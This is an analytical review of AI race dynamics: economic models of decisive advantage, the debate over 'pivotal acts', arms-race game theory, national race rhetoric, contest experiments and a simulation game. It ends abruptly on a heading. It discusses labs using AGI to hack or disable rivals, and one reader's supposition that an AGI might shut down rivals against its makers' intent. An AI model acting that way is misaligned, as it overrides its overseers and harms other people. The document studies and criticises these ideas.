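*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when a temporary lead in AGI would become lasting. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a competitive state in which a lead reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time, barring a large outside shock. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this advantage implies nothing about whether the leader could or would coerce anyone.

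The model has two economies, and the leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, copying and catch-up investment tend to shrink its lead in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Sytsma identifies three mechanisms that can overcome this tendency. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so the gap in quality widens by itself. In a development flywheel, wide use generates experience that improves the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. In a hardware moat, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows more use, better AI and still more income.

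The flywheel works if feedback builds the leads faster than they fade. Let β be the rate at which a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and ρ the rate at which a lead in quality adds to the lead in use. If hardware is plentiful and the two leads would otherwise fade at yearly rates *d*ₓ and *d*ᵤ, the gap grows when βρ is greater than *d*ₓ*d*ᵤ. If both leads fade at 20% a year, *d*ₓ*d*ᵤ is 0.04, so the gap grows when β and ρ are both 0.3 (βρ = 0.09) but not when they are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01).

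If hardware is scarce, whether the gap grows depends on how strongly a lead in income raises investment in hardware, which Sytsma calls μ. The gap grows when βμ is greater than *d*ₓ(*d*ₕ − μ), where *d*ₕ is the rate at which a hardware lead fades. If β and both fading rates are 0.2, the threshold for μ is 0.1, so the lead fades when μ is 0.05 and grows when it is 0.12.

The model describes whole economies and has no term for expectations, but expectations could matter if it were adapted to firms. The leader in the model invests out of income it already has, whereas a lab can raise money on income that investors only expect. In that version, if belief in a single winner raised a lab's μ from 0.05 to 0.12, a lead that would have faded would grow instead.

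Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth of the runs converged. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years, depending on how long the head start was and how quickly capital adjusted. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion, 80 a hardware moat and only two a pure flywheel.

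These shares are a poor guide to what is likely. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so more than three-fifths of the draws had one built in. The top of the range is also based on the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up in software research stays with the leader. Sytsma presents the results as conditional on such assumptions, not as forecasts.

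A lasting lead does not have to be large. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, which would be too small a gap to produce a singleton.

Technological leads have mostly eroded in the past. A summary essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors as others copied them and returns diminished. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. The essay cautions that catching up in models doesn't close the gap in data centres or in how widely an economy uses AI.

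A follower can also act against the leader. Sytsma tests a package of measures that slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, starting when the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally helped, so a rival that expects a lead to become permanent has a reason to act while the lead is small, which could keep it from becoming permanent.

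### What would have to be measured

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI use is growing, how intensively leaders invest in hardware, and how much models improve through use. For competition between labs, several comparisons would help show whether *b* is high or low.

| What to measure | Leads tend to grow if | Leads tend to shrink if |
|---|---|---|
| Time a rival takes to match the leader's best model | It gets longer | It gets shorter |
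| Improvement in a model from extra users | It stays large as the lab grows | It soon levels off |
| Cost to a customer of switching labs | It is high, and most use one lab | It is low, and many use several |
| Gains from AI-assisted research | The leader keeps most of them | Rivals get similar tools |
| Investors' response to a lab's perceived chances | Money moves heavily to the favourite | High prices or spread bets limit the move |

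The record of lead changes and of the gap to openly available models is mainly evidence of how long rivals take to catch up. Only the measurement of investors tests whether belief in a winner helps to produce one, because the other measurements could show increasing returns even if nobody had ever predicted a winner.

The effect of a lab's reputation is hard to separate from the effect of its real prospects, because releasing an excellent model improves both. An influential forecast later found to contain an error could separate the two. If money and staff moved towards the favourite before anyone noticed the error, and the lab kept the resulting lead after the correction, the forecast would have helped to bring about the outcome it predicted.

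## Whether declaring a plan to win provokes rivals: the arguments

In the race models, a developer that believes the winner will gain a decisive prize speeds up its rivals mainly by persuading them to believe it too. Publishing a plan to win is one way to persuade them. It can also frighten rivals in a way that heavy spending doesn't, because it makes them ask what the winner will do to the losers.

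The most extreme plan of this kind is a pivotal act, in which one project uses advanced AI to stop all the others by force or threat. Its supporters argue that badly built AGI could kill everyone, and that even if the first group builds it safely, a less careful group will probably build an unsafe version later. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to shut the rest down. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had heard this argument from dozens of people by the time he wrote *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, partly because he thinks intending such an act does harm long before anyone could carry it out.

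### The harm in intending a pivotal act

Critch imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to hack its competitors, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, or threaten them until they close. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would become less willing to support them. The same attitude would also cause trouble within the institution. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and might suspect a new colleague who questioned the plan of being ready to betray it.

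People would also leave for other companies and tell their new colleagues about the plan. Those colleagues would learn that a competitor was willing to break into their property, and might fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch expects this fear to make rival labs more desperate and more willing to take risks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the plan raises enmity, because each team expects a rival's victory to end its own work.

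The institution might also act too soon, because once it had a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch is describing pressure on the institution's staff, but a rival that expected them to act would have the same reason to strike first.

His follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that the head of such a lab employs people willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good, and so has to wonder whether one of them will leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the lab.

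All this rests on Critch's judgement of how people behave rather than an actual case. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts, but he thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not share their view. If he was right, no leading lab had adopted the plan, so nobody could observe how rivals would respond to it.

Critch thinks humanity should develop tools for disabling hardware to stop dangerous AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. A lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

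### Whether broad agreement would be harder still

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that outsiders would help. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scientists had demonstrated frightening results and people had proposed rules, but the world had not banned the research. He expected AI to be harder to ban, because its dangers are less obvious and the money at stake is far greater.

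Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting the major governments to act together. Critch answered that any project capable of the act would first greatly frighten other labs. Wentworth replied that he saw the argument but still thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions.

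They disagree partly about how large that reaction would be. If a lab acting alone had a 10% chance of success and a joint effort had 0.1%, the reaction would have to remove 99% of the lab's chance to make the two equal. But a fair comparison must also count the cases in which the plan frightens everyone into racing and the lab never carries it out. Neither of them estimated the harm from those cases.

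About a year later, Wentworth conceded part of the argument. He wrote that governments had moved at least slightly closer to stopping AI development, so he deserved to lose some credit for his first reply, but he still did not expect a ban.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of a pivotal act, was harsher. He called the plan for humanity to build emergency shutdown tools obviously impossible, and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be much easier. Critch replied that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were a detached observer, but that giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive.

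*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives Critch's fuller answer, which is that many institutions could each carry out part of the change that a pivotal act would impose all at once. In his example, several states and companies separately make the internet more secure and install devices that disable any infrastructure running rogue AI. Critch doesn't predict that this will succeed, but he thinks it is safer and more practical, partly because nobody would alarm others by trying to change the whole world alone.

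A gradual process is difficult because it has to stop every reckless project. In a passage that Critch quotes, Yudkowsky argues that burning all the world's AI chips would stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later, whereas improving public debate would not. Even if somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. In the comments on the follow-up, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. If he is right, an international scheme strong enough to stop everybody could alarm the countries outside it as much as a lab with the same powers would.

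A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought the choice was less stark, because any realistic strategy needs both technical and political ability and can make up for less of one with more of the other. Critch agreed, and added that technical ability is more useful for acting alone and political ability for acting with other people's consent.

Another reader's objection to the pivotal act implies that it is an attempt to create a singleton. The reader argued that if a lab destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would treat it as an enemy and the chip factories would soon reopen. To make the act last, the lab would have to defeat the world's armed forces and then govern, or persuade governments to go along with it.

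The most important comment on causation came from a reader who thought developers already had so many reasons to race that this one would add little. The reader also noted that a well-aligned AGI might shut down dangerous rivals whatever its makers had intended, and that other labs would realise this. If so, a lab could not reassure its competitors simply by giving up the plan.

### A race in which only one project finishes

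An EA Forum reader posted a small two-player game to show how a credible plan for a pivotal act could drive a race. The reader warned that they had used software for the algebra and had not checked it carefully, but the basic result is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, gains 10 if it is first to build safe AI, and gets nothing if its rival succeeds. Each project that runs to completion has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

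| Who races | Payoff to one side if the winner stops the other project | Payoff if both projects continue |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0 |
| This side only | −1 | −1 |
| The rival only | −10 | −10 |
| Both sides | −5.5 | −15 |

If the winner stops the other project, only one project ever finishes. Joining a rival's race therefore adds no danger and gives a side an even chance of winning, so each side prefers to race if it expects the other to. If both projects continue, joining adds a second risk of catastrophe, and each side does better to hold back regardless of what the other does.

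Supporters of pivotal acts could use the same game to defend them. If both sides race anyway, the chance of catastrophe in the game is 10% when the winner stops the loser and 19% when it doesn't. The plan makes a race more likely but less dangerous, so whether it does more harm than good depends on how likely a race would have been without it.

### How a small fear can spread

In that game, each side knows what the other wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, removes that certainty. It models two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's.

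A country that arms alone gains μ, before subtracting the cost of arming. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*, which is larger than μ. A country that thinks the other will arm with probability *q* does best to arm when its cost of arming is below (1 − *q*)μ + *qd*. If its cost is below μ, it will arm whatever it expects the other to do. Every other country would prefer that neither side arm.

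In an invented example, the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 100, μ is 5 and *d* is 110, so each country sees a 5% chance that the other is committed to arming. That chance makes arming worthwhile for any country with a cost below about 10, which raises the chance of facing an armed rival to about 10%. At 10%, arming is worthwhile up to a cost of about 16, which raises the chance to about 16%. After 15 steps, every country arms, including the most reluctant. Each government can go through these steps by reasoning alone, so both can arm at once without either having seen the other do anything.

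Baliga and Sjöström find general conditions under which an arms race is certain, even if there is only a small chance that either country is committed to one. If *d* is 60 in the example, though, fear raises the chance of arming only to 11%.

A declaration can increase the fear in two ways. A government that announces a plan to win looks more like the committed kind, and one that says the winner will dominate everybody else makes falling behind look worse. In the example, the second has a much larger effect. With *d* at 60, raising μ from 5 to 10 doubles the chance of facing a committed country to 10%, but raises the chance of arming only from 11% to 20%. Keeping μ at 5 and raising *d* to 110 makes arming certain.

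Talking can also calm the two sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that if committed countries are rare enough, exchanging messages before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely, even though neither side gives anything up by sending them. The content of a government's statements may therefore matter more than whether it makes any. The model doesn't include commercial demand for AI, which gives both countries a reason to build data centres even if neither fears the other.

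### National plans for a decisive lead

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that talk of an AI race is dangerous, as is the race itself. They warn that developers and governments could neglect safety and that conflict could become more likely. Writing in 2017, they already saw real changes behind the rhetoric. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced its aim of global leadership in AI, which also worried Elon Musk, then a co-chair of OpenAI. American declarations therefore can't have started the whole process. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that researchers look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead.

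*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a different self-fulfilling prophecy. If fear of falling behind leads the United States to accept lower safety standards, it may put unreliable AI into military systems and critical infrastructure. Adversaries could then exploit the flaws, leaving the United States weaker.

In their 2024 essays, Aschenbrenner and Amodei described what a decisive lead would make possible. Aschenbrenner predicted that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't". He thought China was still a serious contender and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued that if the United States were far enough ahead, it could spend part of its lead on extra safety work and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

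In Amodei's plan, the coalition of democracies would use its military superiority to bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held as the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Both men offered other countries something, but a government that distrusted the United States would have to let it become dominant first and hope it kept its promises.

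*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the premises of these plans make a race self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, an American project to build it would threaten China's survival. Chinese strategists put great weight on both sides remaining vulnerable, and such a project would end that. China could try to steal the technology, and if it succeeded, the American lead would disappear. If theft were impossible, China might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

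Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but such a large project would be hard to conceal, given its energy use, supply chains and staff. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for the United States to slow down for safety.

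Public arguments for a decisive lead undermine the first two of these. Any foreign government can learn from them why superintelligence matters and what kind of project to look for. Katzke and Futerman think Amodei's words about military superiority give China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that the leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would make an AI harder to control. Even if the Americans did control it, a single company, project leader or part of the security establishment could gain power over the rest of the country and destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

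The danger of war is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues point out that many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. The United States did, however, risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The more governments doubt superintelligence, the less an announced plan to build it will provoke them.

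Rendall and colleagues are also unconvinced by Aschenbrenner's safety argument. They say it holds only if the United States wins, avoids a Chinese attack on the way, and then intimidates or disarms China without unacceptable harm. The US government would also have to be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

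### The case for seeking a lead anyway

Opponents of racing have set out much of the case for it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) begins with the four assumptions behind that case: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or will probably start. If all four are true, a country that holds back may hand permanent control to an authoritarian government.

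They add three arguments for speed. People would get the medical and economic benefits of AGI sooner. Researchers may need to study advanced systems, and use them as assistants, to learn how to make them safe. And once AI speeds up its own development, a country that has fallen behind may not have time to catch up.

A long lead could also calm a race if it makes the trailing state hold back, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the race or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, there is some case for getting through it quickly to limit the confusion.

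The strongest argument for a lead is that rivals may race regardless. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building it halves the risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead.

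But American policy can affect the 20%. Suppose the chance that China would build superintelligence was 5% before the United States announced its plan and 20% afterwards. Holding back would have been safer before the announcement, which raised the risk to the level that seemed to justify the plan. If the chance was 20% all along, the announcement did little harm and the case for building was already sound.

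Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple set of payoffs for one country to show where they disagree with advocates of racing. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Who races | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country only | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
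| Both countries | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They lower the last payoff in the second row because they think a winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate. AI companies can't yet stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, and a slightly weaker AI might be enough for a rival to defend itself. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the last column, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival races, so even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. If racing alone were worth 2, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* uses payoffs that favour restraint more, with mutual restraint worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is then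 better even if the rival is only 11% likely to hold back. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks it would be to race and win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more convincingly that countries influence each other. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible, and so help cause the race it predicted. A country that holds back can still offer cooperation or try deterrence. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

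One proposal for deterrence is that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow a race but not stop it permanently, since better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. The proposal also shows that a rival faced with a plan to win could try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, instead of racing to build it first.

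### What is known about China's response

Some published evidence suggests that China had not responded by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Their reasons were that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls in AI than in the nuclear arms race.

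Both papers rely partly on the work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the later paper with one other author. The agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. All of these authors also oppose racing.

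There is some evidence that declaring a plan to win provokes rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. This came after the American essays and the Trump administration's AI plan, "Winning the Race", but the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. China had set its own goal of leadership in AI years earlier, and it had commercial reasons to pursue advanced models. Public statements are also a poor guide to a programme that a government would want to keep secret.

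The motives on the American side are uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from technology companies, which may benefit from exaggerating the threat. OpenAI, for example, has argued that some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China. A company that wants lighter regulation for commercial reasons might argue this even if it did not believe that one country would end up dominant.

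Better evidence would be a Chinese budget or policy that changed soon after an American announcement, along with internal records in which officials gave the announcement as a reason. Even then, the announcement could have made a singleton less likely, because the United States would face a more determined competitor.

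## Experiments and simulation games

Governments don't open their records during a race, so it is hard to tell why they act as they do. In a laboratory, researchers can set the rules of a race, watch every move and change one rule to see what difference it makes. They can also ask people to play the governments and companies in a simulated race. Both methods show how real people behave, while the race models rely on assumptions about behavior.

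### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

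In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and paid slightly more per round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

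The table shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round and what players would earn on average if they made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

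At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe gives a player the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival's choice gives the higher payoff, so the players face something like the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. But restraint is fragile, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win, and it carries a risk of at most 10%.

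Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected participants' taste for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The group with a maximum risk of 10% did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group after the first results had surprised them.

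Their other findings are exploratory, meaning they decided what to look for after the planned tests had failed. This makes the findings weaker evidence, since anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. The next table converts the estimates from their fullest model into the chance that a player chooses Unsafe, if that chance would otherwise be 50%. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

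| Situation | Chance of choosing Unsafe | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 65% | 0.002 |
| The player is one step ahead | 43% | 0.048 |
| The player is one step behind | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 55% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The response to the rival's last move is the best supported of these, but in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the 65% falls to 57% and the *p*-value rises to 0.057. They also warn that the link may not be causal, because each player's choices depend on everything both players have done before. Players also commonly copy an opponent's last move in repeated games that have nothing to do with racing.

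The paper's title finding, that falling behind makes people reckless, has weaker support. The *p*-value rises to 0.113 if the model leaves out first-round choices. The figures for position also apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. If a player has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect reverses, and a player who is a step ahead has an estimated 54% chance of choosing Unsafe again. There is no clear effect in a simpler model where position affects everyone in the same way.

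Every pair competed for a prize of the same size under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people race harder because they expect a single winner. It suggests how a race could spread without that belief, since a lab that sees a rival cut corners may do the same whatever it thinks of the prize. It is weaker evidence on whether people would risk everybody's safety, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind part of the work on a moratorium.

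### Who enters when the winner takes everything

Economists have run contests that differ only in how they divide the prize. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, gave 69 students at Purdue University five minutes to add up as many sets of two-digit numbers as they could. The students could work alone for 40 cents a correct answer or enter a contest against three others for a prize of $20. In some rounds the best performer would win the whole prize, and in others the contestants would split it in proportion to their correct answers. The opponents were earlier participants whose results had been recorded, and students saw how well each one had done in a practice round before deciding whether to enter.

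| Opponents | Entered when the winner took all | Entered when contestants shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A group with one "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

Winner-take-all prizes clearly deterred entry, which counts against the idea that people who expect a single winner will crowd into the race. The effect was largest when students could see an outstanding opponent. In a typical group of this kind, the three opponents had solved about 35 problems in total in the practice round, and the best of them had solved 22. A student who could solve 12 had almost no chance of beating the best opponent, but could expect about $5.20 from a shared prize, slightly more than the $4.80 they would earn by working alone.

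Contestants solved 40% more problems in total with shared prizes than with winner-take-all prizes, because more students entered. Individual students did about equally well in both kinds of contest. Students who stayed out also solved problems, and counting their work makes the totals almost the same, at 2,580 with shared prizes and 2,517 with winner-take-all prizes. For AI, it therefore matters what discouraged people do instead. Someone who decides against founding a lab because the leader looks unbeatable may go to work for the leader, which would reduce the number of competitors and also strengthen the leader.

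Strong competitors were not deterred from entering, and many weak ones entered when they should have stayed out. Cason and colleagues estimate that 36% of decisions to enter were mistakes, meaning that the student's expected earnings were higher alone, while only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistakes. In another laboratory study, *Contests with entry fees*, too many people also took part when the fee was high. If founders of AI labs are similarly overconfident, their field could stay crowded even when everyone in it expects one winner.

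The students' opponents had already finished, so they couldn't react to the students' decisions. A new AI lab, however, can alarm its rivals or attract imitators, so the experiment captures only how the prize affects the person deciding whether to enter.

### How much the contestants spend

The effect on effort is different when people can't stay out of the contest. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) put 144 students into two-player contests for a prize of 100 and let them buy effort. Each student played three versions. In one, the better performer took the prize. In another, a lottery picked a single winner, and better performance raised a player's chance of winning. In the third, the players shared the prize in proportion to performance. Luck also affected performance, more in some sessions than in others.

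The average payoffs imply the following spending per player, next to what the theory predicts for players who care only about money and are indifferent to risk:

| Contest | Predicted, less luck | Actual, less luck | Predicted, more luck | Actual, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 50 | 43 | 25 | 29 |
| Lottery winner takes all | 12 | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Players share the prize | 12 | 23 | 10 | 21 |

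The lottery resembles the Tullock contest used in the race models, but the predictions here are lower because the cost rose with the square of effort. Players spent about two and a half times the predicted amount. *Contests with entry fees* also found overspending, at every fee level and in groups of two and three. The race models may therefore underestimate how hard real people compete, though students playing for a few dollars are a poor guide to the size of the error.

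The most useful comparison is between the lottery and the shared prize, because an extra unit of effort has the same expected return in both, so the theory predicts no difference in effort. But players spent 32% more in the lottery than with the shared prize when luck mattered less, and 15% more when it mattered more. An all-or-nothing result seems to increase effort even if it doesn't increase a player's expected earnings.

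Part of the reason may be that people like winning. In another contest, which had no prize, 58% of the students still spent money to win, and those who spent the most also tended to put more effort into the other contests. Risk-averse students put less effort into all three main contests, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han found that risk preferences had no effect in their race.

The two experiments by Cason and colleagues point to opposing effects on total effort. In the first, winner-take-all prizes cut the number of entrants by about a third, so each remaining entrant would have to spend about 50% more to keep the total the same. In the second, spending rose by that much over a shared prize in only one of the four winner-take-all conditions, the one in which the better performer won and luck mattered less. Combining such different experiments is crude, but it suggests that expecting a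 single winner would speed up a race mainly when skill decides it or when the competitors are already committed. If fewer competitors each spent more, the field would also be more concentrated, whether or not the race sped up.

### Playing the governments and the companies

In role-playing games, people can respond to a rival in ways a laboratory contest doesn't allow, such as spying, negotiating or going to war. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

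Most sessions had eight to twelve players. They came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies and similar groups, and at least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among possible advances. It can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it must then roll dice to see whether it is safe.

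Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly give rough impressions rather than counts of how often things happened, and the facilitators had completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| Several teams built transformative AI in the final turn | Often |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing | In quite a few games |
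| China used force against Taiwan over chips | In about a third of the most recent games |
| One side won early through a decisive strategic advantage | Not often |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| Governments agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly | In a few games, and teams often broke the agreement |
| A team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern | Never, though facilitators nearly always offered the choice |

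The runners-up that attacked were usually a government and its allied company, and they typically used a cyber operation to shut down the leader's project or steal its technology. A successful theft late in the game could erase a lead built over the whole session. The facilitators thought trailing players felt justified in attacking because a rival's AI looked like a threat to their country's existence. The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an earlier agreement that each side will keep its independence whoever wins. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, in which fear of what happens to the loser does more to cause a race than the attraction of getting ahead.

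The games therefore support the claim that a rival close to victory provokes dangerous reactions, but they offer little evidence that racing produces a singleton. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the usual pattern as "winners take all" because several teams so often finished together. The companies raced even though players tended to resist the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, so that belief can't have been necessary for the racing.

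The rules explain some of this. Everyone knew that transformative AI was the goal, and the game had a last turn, which probably encouraged a rush at the end. Military, cyber and political power all counted towards winning, so players had a reason to build the means to attack. A facilitator could also announce that someone outside the teams had made a key discovery, which helped trailing teams catch up. The game left start-ups out of its main story, so it couldn't show whether fear of a leading lab would cause people to found another.

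The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote up the results, comparing notes throughout. They wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans who had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The players' choices are better evidence of what informed Westerners expect from a race than of what governments would do in one.

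### How to test the belief itself

None of these studies changed what people believed about a single winner while keeping the real rules the same. Cason and colleagues changed the prize and told all the participants how it worked, but in AI nobody knows whether the winner will take everything.

A better experiment would leave the number of winners open. Four players could each choose to enter a race or keep their money. Each entrant would divide a budget between speed and safety, and several other participants would decide which entrants to fund. A player who finished far enough ahead would take the whole prize. Otherwise, the entrants would share it in proportion to their progress.

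Before starting, each group would watch a recording of one earlier race, picked at random. Some groups would see one player dominate, and others would see the players share the prize. Nobody would have to lie to the participants, and chance alone would determine which groups came to expect a single winner. This is the test Biggs asks for, since the groups would differ only in that belief.

The researchers would then compare how much players in each group spent on speed, how much of the funding went to the favourite, and how often one player got far enough ahead to take everything. If a single winner was more common in the groups that expected one, the belief would have helped to create one. If it was less common, the belief would have been self-defeating. In a further version, one player in half of the groups could announce a plan to dominate, to see whether the others entered, gave up or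 cut corners.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the recording had about as much effect as lowering the maximum risk from 60% to 10% did in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the standard formula gives about 140 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. Stakes of a few pounds can't reproduce the fear that a rival will rule the world, so finding no effect would be weaker evidence than finding one.

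Facilitators of a game like Intelligence Rising could try something similar. They could tell half of the groups that most experts expect the first team to dominate permanently, and the other half that most expect a lasting balance, provided real surveys supported both statements. But each role-playing game takes hours and produces only one outcome. If facilitators split 43 games into two halves, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as trailing teams attacking in 70% of the games in one half and 30% in the other.

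## The founding records of DeepMind and OpenAI

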